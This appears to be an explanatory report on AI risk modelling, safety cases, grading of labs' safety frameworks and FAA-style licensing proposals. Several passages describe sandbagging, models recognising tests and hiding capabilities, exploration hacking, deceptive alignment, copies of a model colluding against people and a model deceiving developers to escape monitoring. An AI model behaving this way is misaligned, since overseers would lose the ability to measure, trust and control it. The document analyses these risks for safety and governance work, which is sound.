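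When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the method takes the highest estimate. The summary also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues want to avoid hiding a serious risk in an average, but taking the highest level can understate the total. Ten separate scenarios with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each add up to about 1 in 100, while the highest single figure is still 1 in 1,000. A fault tree would add the probabilities, as the one for the pressure tank did. The method lists every scenario, so a reader could add them too.

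The tool was an early test version of a spreadsheet when the paper came out. Its developers say its estimates depend on subjective judgement and different assessors may not reproduce them exactly.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a workshop where 22 experts looked at the field more broadly. It finds classical probabilistic risk assessment a poor fit for AI because the method assumes that engineers can list the ways a system fails in advance. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against historical records, as insurers do with flood models. Many models also cover only a few scenarios, so their totals may be closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate.

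Some teams use language models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it is circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system that the team is assessing.

### Safeguards that miss the same cases

Most current risk models also assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too, so multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent underestimates the chance of both.

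The same mistake hides common-cause failures among safeguards. Suppose a lab trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a prompt filter, and has another model check the answers. If each safeguard misses 1 dangerous request in 10 and the misses are independent, all three miss 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that defeats all three, such as an unusual language that none of them handles well. That happens in 1 request in 100 (0.1 × 0.1). The remaining misses are independent and have a probability of 0.09 for each safeguard, so all three coincide with a probability of 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total probability that all three fail together is about 0.0107, or 1 in 93, which is almost eleven times what the lab expected.

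| Change to the safeguards | All of them miss |
|---|---|
| Three safeguards, all misses independent | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three safeguards, a tenth of misses shared | 1 in 93 |
| A fourth safeguard with the same shared weakness | 1 in 99 |
| Three safeguards, a twentieth of misses shared | 1 in 171 |

Halving the shared weakness helps much more than adding a fourth safeguard.

A lab can create such a shared weakness by building its filter and checker from the same model they protect, or by training all three on much the same data. A telecoms engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wants one AI system to generate the product and a separate, independent one to generate its guardrails, much as companies separate developers from testers. That should help, although models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. An ordinary program that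 limits what the model can access would differ from it more than another AI model would.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that diversity clearly improves reliability but that its benefit is hard to quantify. Butler and Finelli went further, concluding that no experiment could show that separately written programs fail independently in extremely reliable systems. When about 1 in 93 dangerous requests gets past all three safeguards, however, a lab can measure how much their misses overlap. Of 10,000 dangerous test requests, about 10 should get past all three if the misses are independent, compared with about 107 in the example above. But attackers don't choose requests at random. Once they find the shared weakness, they will keep using it, and the average over the lab's test set will no longer reflect the risk.

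### Invented precision

An obvious objection to these estimates is that the numbers are made up. A figure such as 1 in 2,000 looks like a measurement even if it is three guesses multiplied together. Some participants in the 2026 workshop worried that adding detail to a model can give a false sense of accuracy, and Jackson and colleagues note that small changes in the assumptions can produce large changes in the result. Safety engineers have had the same argument about ordinary software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini say that the aviation target itself excludes software faults.

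Wisakanto and colleagues reply that their method uses bands because precise figures would be spurious. They think a rough estimate with written reasons is better than calling a catastrophe "plausible", because other people can then see which assumption they disagree with. Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when the rest of a system has them. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases but not all, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try.

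The reply is convincing for comparisons. Two teams may disagree about the expected damage from AI-assisted hacking and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. The overlap calculation can likewise show a lab that a fourth similar filter isn't worth adding, even if the lab doesn't know exactly what share of misses the filters have in common.

To show that an AI model is safe enough to release, a lab needs an upper limit on the risk. A risk model that leaves out unknown scenarios cannot provide one. A high estimate from such a model can still be a good reason to delay a release if its inputs are sound, but a low estimate may only mean that the assessors left something out.

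## Safety cases at the UK AI Security Institute and the criticism from York

By early 2024, researchers and lawmakers wanted labs to show that their models were safe, but few had explained what that would involve. A Californian bill, for example, asked developers for a "positive safety determination" that excluded hazardous capabilities. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed that labs write safety cases, as several British industries already did. They described four kinds of argument, in the order they expected labs to need them as models improve:

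| Argument | What the lab claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even with no restrictions on it |
| Control | The model might be able to, but the safeguards around it would prevent it |
| Trustworthiness | The model would be able to, but it reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model safe |

The paper divides these into sixteen more specific arguments and rates each on how soon a lab could use it, how much confidence it could give, and how well it would work for very powerful models. None gets the top rating on all three.

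In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues described what a finished safety case would contain: objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. In their example, the case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and software tools, and for a limited amount of extra training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the lab has to write a new case. They distinguish a safety case from a safety framework, which covers all of a lab's models and might say that a model below some capability threshold needs no extra safeguards. A safety case covers one model and also has to justify the threshold.

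The two papers illustrate "safe enough" with different numbers. Clymer and colleagues suggest a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period. Buhl and colleagues suggest one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a model deployed for a year, the second limit is 10,000 times stricter.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a safety case programme in August 2024. It said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. It therefore planned to write sketches, which work through one safety method in detail and guess at whatever is unknown, and to combine them with more general templates that labs could reuse. Its partners included Apollo Research, Redwood Research, GovAI and two unnamed labs.

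AISI warned that the 2024 sketches would not give high confidence, because they would rely on assumed results from experiments that nobody had run. Researchers disagreed even about whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures. AISI saw this disagreement as a reason to start early, because critics can examine an argument more easily when it is written down.

### A safety case for cyberattacks

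In November 2024, researchers from GovAI and the institute published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which shows in detail how a lab could argue that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They chose this kind of argument, called an inability argument, because it is the simplest and labs already relied on it, often without spelling it out.

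The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues give no numerical limit because they think nobody could reliably check whether a model met it. They then break the claim down until tests can support it:

1. **Types of attack.** The lab separates conventional cyberattacks, which it can list and test for, from novel ones, which it cannot.
2. **Risk models.** Each conventional risk combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person with no technical training tries to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The lab claims that its model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
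3. **Test tasks.** The lab can't let people attack a real power station, so it uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them.
4. **Pass mark.** The lab estimates how well non-experts and apprentices do on the exercises with only an internet search to help them, and sets the limit for the model accordingly.
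5. **Testing.** The model attempts the exercises by itself or with some human help. In a different kind of test, called an uplift experiment, people attempt them with the model's help.

If, for example, apprentices solve 40% of the exercises and the model solves 25%, the lab can claim that the model is less capable than an apprentice, provided that several other claims are true. The template lists the evidence for each of those claims and the remaining doubts, called defeaters.

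| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The lab has listed the attacks that matter | Earlier research, outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| The exercises and pass mark reflect real attacks | Experiments with people, expert estimates | The lab picks exercises its model does badly on |
| The testers got the best out of the model | Records of their attempts, independent review | Attackers have better techniques or data |
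| The model did not underperform on purpose | Further training on the exercises | The training fails to bring out a hidden ability |
| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring, a revision plan, an emergency plan | Harm spreads before the lab can react |

### Where the argument could fail

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. Testers try different prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on relevant examples. Goemans and colleagues want them to continue until the gains become small. If testers stop too early, a model that scored 25% might reach 45% when an attacker uses it with better tools. Similarly, Clymer and colleagues note that users may collectively put more effort into getting around a model's safeguards than the lab's testers did. A lab can allow for this by rejecting models at a lower score, though it would then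 also reject some harmless ones.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models of the time could do this. Their main check is to train the model on solved exercises and see whether its score jumps. They argue that a model could not resist this training without a sudden gain in ability, which the lab might notice by comparing it with earlier models. But the check can fail if the solved exercises use a method that doesn't suit the model, or if the training doesn't carry over to new exercises. Then a low score, like the 500 failed questions about nerve agents, would be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

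The lab may also have missed a threat altogether. Under the template, labs should test at least the easiest harmful tasks, on the reasoning that a model that fails those is unlikely to enable anything worse. This assumes that models find the same tasks easy as people do, which is not always true. The tests also measure only whether the model makes an attacker more skilled, so the scores would not reflect the threat from a criminal who learned nothing from the model but could use it to launch a thousand times as many attacks. Goemans and colleagues list this increase in scale as a subject for further research, along with attacks by AI systems acting without a human.

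Each claim in the template is either true or false, and small doubts about the claims add up. Suppose the argument depends on eight claims and the lab is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the lab would have to be about 99.4% sure of each claim. If any claim is false, the lab has no sound argument that the model is safe, although the model may still be safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to a cyber inability argument and finds that confidence in the argument is difficult to quantify.

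An inability argument also no longer holds once a lab believes that its model could enable real cyber harm, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The lab then needs a different argument to justify releasing the model.

### The institute's later work

In early 2025, when labs had published more than 11 safety frameworks, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, presented safety cases as a way to turn the frameworks' plans into action. The institute's researchers also began to write about models with dangerous abilities.

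*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical lab whose AI assistant could help people do harm. The lab pays testers to get past the safeguards, estimates how much effort this takes, and uses the estimate in a numerical model of how much the assistant would help real attackers. The argument therefore depends more on how hard people will work to misuse the assistant than on what it can do.

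The institute's alignment team uses safety cases mainly to plan research. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) explains that the team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that people can work on in parallel. One problem involves debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Another is "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A gap in such a sketch shows the team which experiment or proof is missing, whereas a gap in a nuclear operator's safety case could stop a reactor from running.

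### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

Safety engineers disagreed about safety cases long before AI researchers adopted them, and much of that disagreement goes back to the loss of one aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had been judged safe in its safety case, but fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

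Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review, lists the faults of the Nimrod safety case in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The military outsourced it to the aircraft's original manufacturers for several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed XV230.

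Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally and called the result "paper safety". Consultants wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure but not whether the argument was sound. He also distrusted the diagrams that engineers use to show how claims and evidence fit together. Some were yards long, and he warned that there is "a false comfort in complexity". Most AI safety cases use such diagrams.

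He nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable when engineers use them properly. He recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them but make them shorter, write them in-house and involve the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because the old name encouraged authors to assume the system was safe.

### Leveson's objections and the replies

Nancy Leveson has made the best-known criticisms of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) reduces them to three. Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that supports that conclusion (confirmation bias). They often write the case after the design is finished, too late to improve it, and they may treat the case as paperwork.

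Leveson prefers rules that tell engineers which steps to carry out. In a mailing-list discussion, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids confirmation bias because the engineers don't choose what to show the regulator. This is an advantage only if the regulator already knows which steps are sufficient, and nobody knows this yet for frontier models. Engineers can also still interpret the result of a required test too favourably.

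Leveson (2011) also claims in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that some industries with safety cases and goal-setting rules, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson called this a "bold statement" when reviewing the paper during the American debate after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The comparison is weak evidence unless it allows for how dangerous each industry already was, since Britain introduced offshore safety cases in response to the Piper Alpha disaster.

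Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety engineers who defend the method, reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

Hawkins tries to counter the bias by changing how engineers write the case. After each layer of the argument, they look for reasons it might be wrong before going further. He distinguishes evidence that a claim is false from evidence that the argument for it doesn't work. In the cyber example, a novice breaking into a power station with the model's help would show that the lab's claim was false. If the model had recognised that it was being tested, its score would no longer support the claim, though the claim might still be true.

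Hawkins also wants to separate arguments about the system from arguments about the quality of the evidence, because mixing them makes the main argument hard to find. The cyber template mixes them in the same chain of claims, which covers both what the model can do and how well the testers did their job.

### The criticism from York

In their 2026 paper, Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and notation of the safety case but little of the practice behind it. AI researchers recommend safety cases partly because nuclear power and aviation use them. The paper's most general point is that if the AI version leaves out those industries' methods, the industries' experience is no longer a reason to adopt it, and researchers should call it something else.

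This is a fair objection to relying on precedent, but Buhl and colleagues also argue that writing out an argument exposes hidden assumptions, which could be true even if no other industry had tried it. The thin evidence for safety cases in other industries also weakens the precedent.

#### Too much attention to release

The most serious criticism is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers need more than crash-free tests to consider an aircraft safe. They also rely on decisions made throughout its design, such as how to protect the engines against bird strikes, and they test those decisions. A lab could similarly record why it removed weapons-related material from the training data, or why it rejected a design whose reasoning people cannot read.

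The York critics also fault a 2025 paper from the institute, which they read as treating a lab's safety culture as relevant only for less capable models. They think safety culture matters more as models become more capable. The same paper proposes a separate safety case for the first stage of training, and they object that this splits up decisions that affect one another.

The institute's published plans are broader than its examples. Its 2024 programme defined a safety case as covering "a particular training or deployment context". When it announced the cyber template, AISI said a full case would also need arguments about safety culture and staff training. Goemans and colleagues expected later safety cases to inform decisions about whether to start or continue training a model. But the template itself deals with release, so the criticism fairly describes the worked example.

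The template's hardest problem is that a model can recognise a test and hide its capabilities. Evidence from development would help, because the model cannot change the lab's records of its training data. If those records show that the lab removed nearly all material on nerve agents, a low score on questions about the subject becomes more believable.

#### A claim without an argument

Feakins and colleagues also found a fault in the cyber template's diagram. It links the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly to three pieces of evidence: monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and an emergency plan. It includes no argument for why these would make the claim true.

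The omission is more than a drawing error, because the missing argument would have to be something like "if a new kind of attack appears, the lab will notice it and withdraw the model before it causes unacceptable harm". That is a claim about how quickly the lab can react, and it is much weaker than "no risk". Goemans and colleagues do note that harm could spread faster than the lab responds, that a lab has strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and that it cannot recall a model that others have already copied. Stating the argument explicitly would have made it clear that these problems undermine the claim itself.

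In the notation York uses, a claim can also rest directly on evidence once it is narrow enough. For example, a test report might be enough to support "The monitoring system covers all customers", but a claim of "no risk" needs an explanation.

#### Risk cases

Clymer and colleagues recommended that outside experts write a "risk case" against each model. A regulator would read it alongside the lab's safety case, as in a trial. The *International AI Safety Report* later cited the idea. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

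But Haddon-Cave's risk case differs from the one in the AI paper. He wanted the people responsible for an aircraft to write a single document under a better name, while Clymer and colleagues want a second document from people with no stake in the release. Rejecting his proposal does not count against theirs, which is closer to the independent challenge that Hawkins recommends. The shared name is unfortunate, and the AI paper gives few details of how the process would work.

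Two smaller objections concern AI researchers' familiarity with safety engineering. Clymer and colleagues suggest turning parts of safety cases into fixed standards, which Feakins and colleagues think would defeat the purpose of a flexible method. Another AI paper proposes a "national security safety case", although engineers have traditionally kept safety and security cases separate. The two are hard to separate for frontier AI, because a safety case about weapons has to consider people who deliberately misuse the model, as York's own example does.

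### York's reworked case

Feakins and colleagues outline an alternative safety case. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that claim are two events that could cause harm. The first is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The second is the model acquiring the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the case makes separate claims about development, deployment and the period after deployment, and supports them with existing AI research.

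The weapons example proceeds in steps:

1. The model has dangerous knowledge because its training data contained some. The lab cannot remove all of it because there is too much data.
2. The lab trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This helps, but some requests still get through.
3. The lab adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
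4. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. The owner also has to consider side effects, such as a model that flatters its users because people rated flattering answers highly.

The cyber template has nobody in this last role. The York outline also shows more clearly which safeguard is meant to address which part of the risk. But it does not specify how much each step reduces the risk or how much residual risk would be acceptable, so a regulator could not use it to decide whether to allow a release.

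The part on deception has the same weakness as the cyber template. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the lab might accept the remainder as residual risk. But those figures come from tests, and the outline gives no way to tell whether the training also taught the model to recognise tests.

Feakins and colleagues also discuss extinction, whose severity might be treated as infinite. Any chance of it would then be unacceptable. They suggest using the ALARP principle to avoid this conclusion. But if the harm is infinite, even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth any finite cost, and the risk owner could never stop adding safeguards. ALARP can only help if somebody first assigns extinction a finite severity.

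### The BIG argument

A year earlier, Habli and six colleagues at York had proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, a structure for all AI safety cases, whether for a pedestrian-detection network or a frontier model. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and privacy. An integrated case connects technical claims to claims about the people and organisations using the system. A grounded case follows established safety practice, starting from the hazards.

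The structure has four parts:

| Part | What it has to show |
|---|---|
| Ethics | The people affected could accept the trade-offs |
| Whole system | Safeguards such as backups and human oversight control the hazards |
| Model for one purpose | The training data and tests suit the task |
| General-purpose model | The lab has dealt with dangerous capabilities |

In one of their examples, an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Doctors identify the hazard that the system might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure when the patient's is already high. The engineers then penalise that recommendation during training. The safety case links the medical claim to the technical one, so a reviewer can check whether the penalty addresses the doctors' concern.

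Habli and colleagues apply similar reasoning to weapons. A model that explains how to make a pathogen causes harm only if someone with the necessary equipment wants to act on the explanation. They conclude that a claim about a dangerous capability is partly a claim about society, and that a safety case should separate the claims about the model from those about society so that people can address each one. The cyber template partly does this by specifying an attacker and a target.

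The BIG argument is most useful to someone building a particular product, such as a hospital that wants to use a language model to summarise patient records. The hospital knows its users and can list its hazards. A lab that releases a general-purpose model knows much less about its users and hazards, and depends mainly on the fourth part of the argument. For that part, Habli and colleagues point to the preliminary templates and sketches that AI researchers were already writing. The BIG argument shows where an inability argument belongs in a larger safety case, but does not make the inability argument stronger.

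### Greenblatt's objection from AI safety

Some AI safety researchers also doubt that labs should write safety cases, for reasons similar to Leveson's. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case would harm the writers' thinking, because they would be looking for reasons to call a model safe. He expects the effect to be worse at AI companies, which probably wouldn't stop if they failed to produce a good case and would want the document to make them look good.

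Greenblatt would rather have labs publish risk reports that collect the evidence for and against catastrophic risk, including security incidents, misbehaviour by models, broken commitments and interviews with staff. The reports would not have to conclude how high the risk is. Independent experts would review them and check that the labs had removed only information they had good reason to keep secret.

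Greenblatt considers the objection that the burden of proof should be on the lab. If evidence is scarce, a lab that finds no compelling evidence of danger seems to have permission to continue, even though it also cannot show that its system is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. He agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws would not be enough to stop a company. He suggests that a lab might include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise, and that it should announce when it can no longer make a convincing one.

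Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described paper safety, which safety engineers also oppose. In their view, a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development and so already does much of what he wants. This answers his objection to the method but not his prediction about the companies. The Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to identify risks. Hawkins quotes the official review's finding that the aims of safety cases were clearly defined at the time, although there was little practical guidance on how to write one. Better guidance might have helped, but stopping a lab from releasing a model with a weak safety case would require somebody outside the lab with the power to refuse the release.

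Joshua Clymer, who led the March 2024 paper, has moved towards Greenblatt's view. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a forum post that collects researchers' opinions, he says risk reports are the better approach for now because safety cases take more work and would restrict AI development more. He still thinks that writing safety cases improves researchers' thinking. Writing them led him to consider a failure too rare to appear in tests, in which one copy of a model turns against people and persuades the other copies to do the same. He concluded that labs may need a variety of models that are unlikely to fail in the same way, much as nuclear engineers use different kinds of systems to guard against common-cause failure.

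Anthropic has since published a 104-page risk report. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's revised safety framework, the report is organised by type of catastrophic risk and informs decisions about releasing models, but does not automatically block a release. The commentary criticises the report's conspicuous omission of some risks and proposes that future reports include a "Risks Not Considered" section explaining why Anthropic left them out.

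## Grading and licensing AI companies on the aviation and nuclear model

In the United States, nobody outside a lab can block the release of a model with a weak safety case. Federal oversight rests mainly on a June 2026 executive order, under which developers may choose to share a model with the government up to 30 days before release, according to MeriTalk. Labs otherwise judge their models under safety frameworks they write themselves, though outsiders can grade those frameworks.

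### Twelve safety frameworks, 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The team worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other industries. For each company and criterion, they published a score, their reasons, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

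Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would score 51% overall.

| Dimension | What the framework should cover | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company finds known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 28% |
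| Risk treatment | Which safeguards apply, and whether they still work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk still have to be developed. A lab could appoint an executive risk officer within weeks, but only Anthropic documents a similar post. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

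In risk analysis, even the companies' combined best practices score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues want each company to state the most risk it will accept and to derive paired thresholds for model capabilities and safeguards from that limit. For a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a framework might require safeguards that stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests. The company would have to explain why 999 is enough. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating a limit, and many of their thresholds depend on vague words such as "severe".

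Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they do not already know about. Their frameworks list categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but include no procedure for finding threats outside the list. Chemical plants use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for this purpose.

The frameworks also give companies a lot of discretion. Under many of them, a company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, others can do the same without breaking a commitment.

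These grades have several limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They are based on written commitments, and a lab may do more or less than it has written. They record whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and the scoring is partly subjective. Companies including Anthropic have since revised their frameworks. The criteria follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the assessment, so a low score partly reflects how far a company's framework differs from SaferAI's own view of good practice. Nobody has graded an airline or a reactor operator on the same 65 criteria, so the 18% does not show how far AI companies are behind those industries.

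The grades are most useful for showing what a court or regulator could hold a company to, which is currently not much. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, whereas in aviation the regulator sets the standard. The fine may discourage bad conduct, but it also gives a company a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, although this does not show that the law caused it.

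### How the FAA approves an aircraft

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA, and block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Axios reported the proposal on 10 June 2026 in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the approval of an aircraft into seven phases. Suppose a company has designed a small electric aircraft that takes off vertically:

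1. The company briefs the FAA on the design and applies for approval.
2. The FAA fixes the "certification basis", the set of rules that this design must meet. Where existing rules do not cover a new feature, it can write special conditions.
3. The company writes a plan for each rule, specifying the tests, calculations or inspections that will show compliance. The FAA decides whether those methods are sound.
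4. The FAA audits the factory and its quality system.
5. The FAA inspects prototypes, and pilots fly them.
6. If the design meets every rule, the FAA issues a type certificate.
7. The FAA issues a production certificate once the company can build the same aircraft repeatedly.

A new type takes five to nine years to certify, and an amended version of an existing type usually three to five.

The FAA has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to oversee nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. It has delegated some of its work to outsiders since the 1920s. A large manufacturer can set up a unit of its own employees who act on the agency's behalf. According to *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese, such a unit may review design data, find that the design complies and draft the data sheet for the type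 certificate. The FAA then has to review the work and agree with it, and only the FAA can issue the certificate. The agency insists that it has never let companies certify themselves.

### What Anthropic's proposal copies and omits

The rules set out in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

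A covered company would publish a safety framework, a report on each substantially more capable model and a risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models, question its staff and publish a review. A government agency could seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

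| | FAA | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The FAA, for each design | The lab, within minimum requirements |
| Who approves the test methods | The FAA, before the tests | Nobody in advance; an evaluator reviews the results |
| Who does the checking | The FAA and delegated employees of the manufacturer | The lab and an outside evaluator, perhaps later a government one |
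| What happens by default | No certificate, so no passengers | The lab may release the model unless the agency acts |

The biggest difference is that an aircraft manufacturer has to wait for FAA approval, while Anthropic's proposal does not require an evaluator to finish before a lab releases a model. The agency would intervene after finding one of four violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a deployed model that poses "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The proposal does not quantify "significant".

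The missing certification basis is harder to fix. Even the FAA has no detailed rules yet for certifying small neural networks, so a regulator of frontier models would start with much less to work from than an aircraft inspector has.

One optional safeguard, "cabined discretion", would move the agency even further from the FAA by letting it act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. If a lab and its evaluator both followed the procedure and concluded that a model was safe, the agency could not act even if its experts disagreed. An FAA engineer who disagrees with a manufacturer's delegated staff can withhold the certificate. Anthropic wants to prevent heavy-handed or politically motivated use of the power, which is a reasonable worry about an agency that could stop a company's main product.

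The proposal has stricter rules on evaluators' independence than aviation does. Aircraft manufacturers employ the people who check their designs on the FAA's behalf. Under the proposal, evaluators could not have a financial interest in the lab, and an agency might assign them at random to stop labs from choosing a lenient one.

Khan's commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), examines a rival plan that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's. In OpenAI's plan, a government evaluator could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and a lab could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Khan points out that the rule would therefore constrain labs least when the evaluator was most overloaded. Khan calls Anthropic's plan "a sharply different answer" because it would let a government block or reverse a release.

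Several of Khan's other objections apply to both plans. There are hardly any qualified auditors for frontier AI, and an auditor whom the lab hires and pays has a conflict of interest. Because there are only about five frontier labs, a government team might be quicker and more independent than private assessors, who make sense when there are too many products for a government to check. Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry does not exist and says a government agency would ideally be able to do the job.

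Defining a reportable incident could also be difficult. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of one. Anthropic's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Someone would have to decide whether an increase was material, and the lab would probably argue that it was not.

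In Congress, the bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would require transparency and third-party audits, and would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). Other bipartisan legislation raised the possibility of shutting down dangerous systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

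### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, after about five years of work, as an amendment to an older 737's type certificate. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both cases the flight control program MCAS relied on one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine the approval of the 737 MAX, and the panel reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, and its chair had once led the US accident investigation board, according to AirInsight.

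FAA pilots and engineers had tested MCAS in flight, but the review panel found that the agency knew too little about what the system did to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reported that too few FAA specialists had worked on the aircraft and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some employees who held FAA authority. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that Boeing had also withheld key information from regulators and pilots.

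Delegation made these failures hard to see. On paper, qualified people had checked the design and the agency had agreed with them. Both Boeing and the FAA later suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argued that the regulations themselves were flawed because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. Its charge that Boeing had captured the FAA is harsher than the panel's reported findings. But the panel, which included FAA members, also found that the agency had not understood MCAS well enough.

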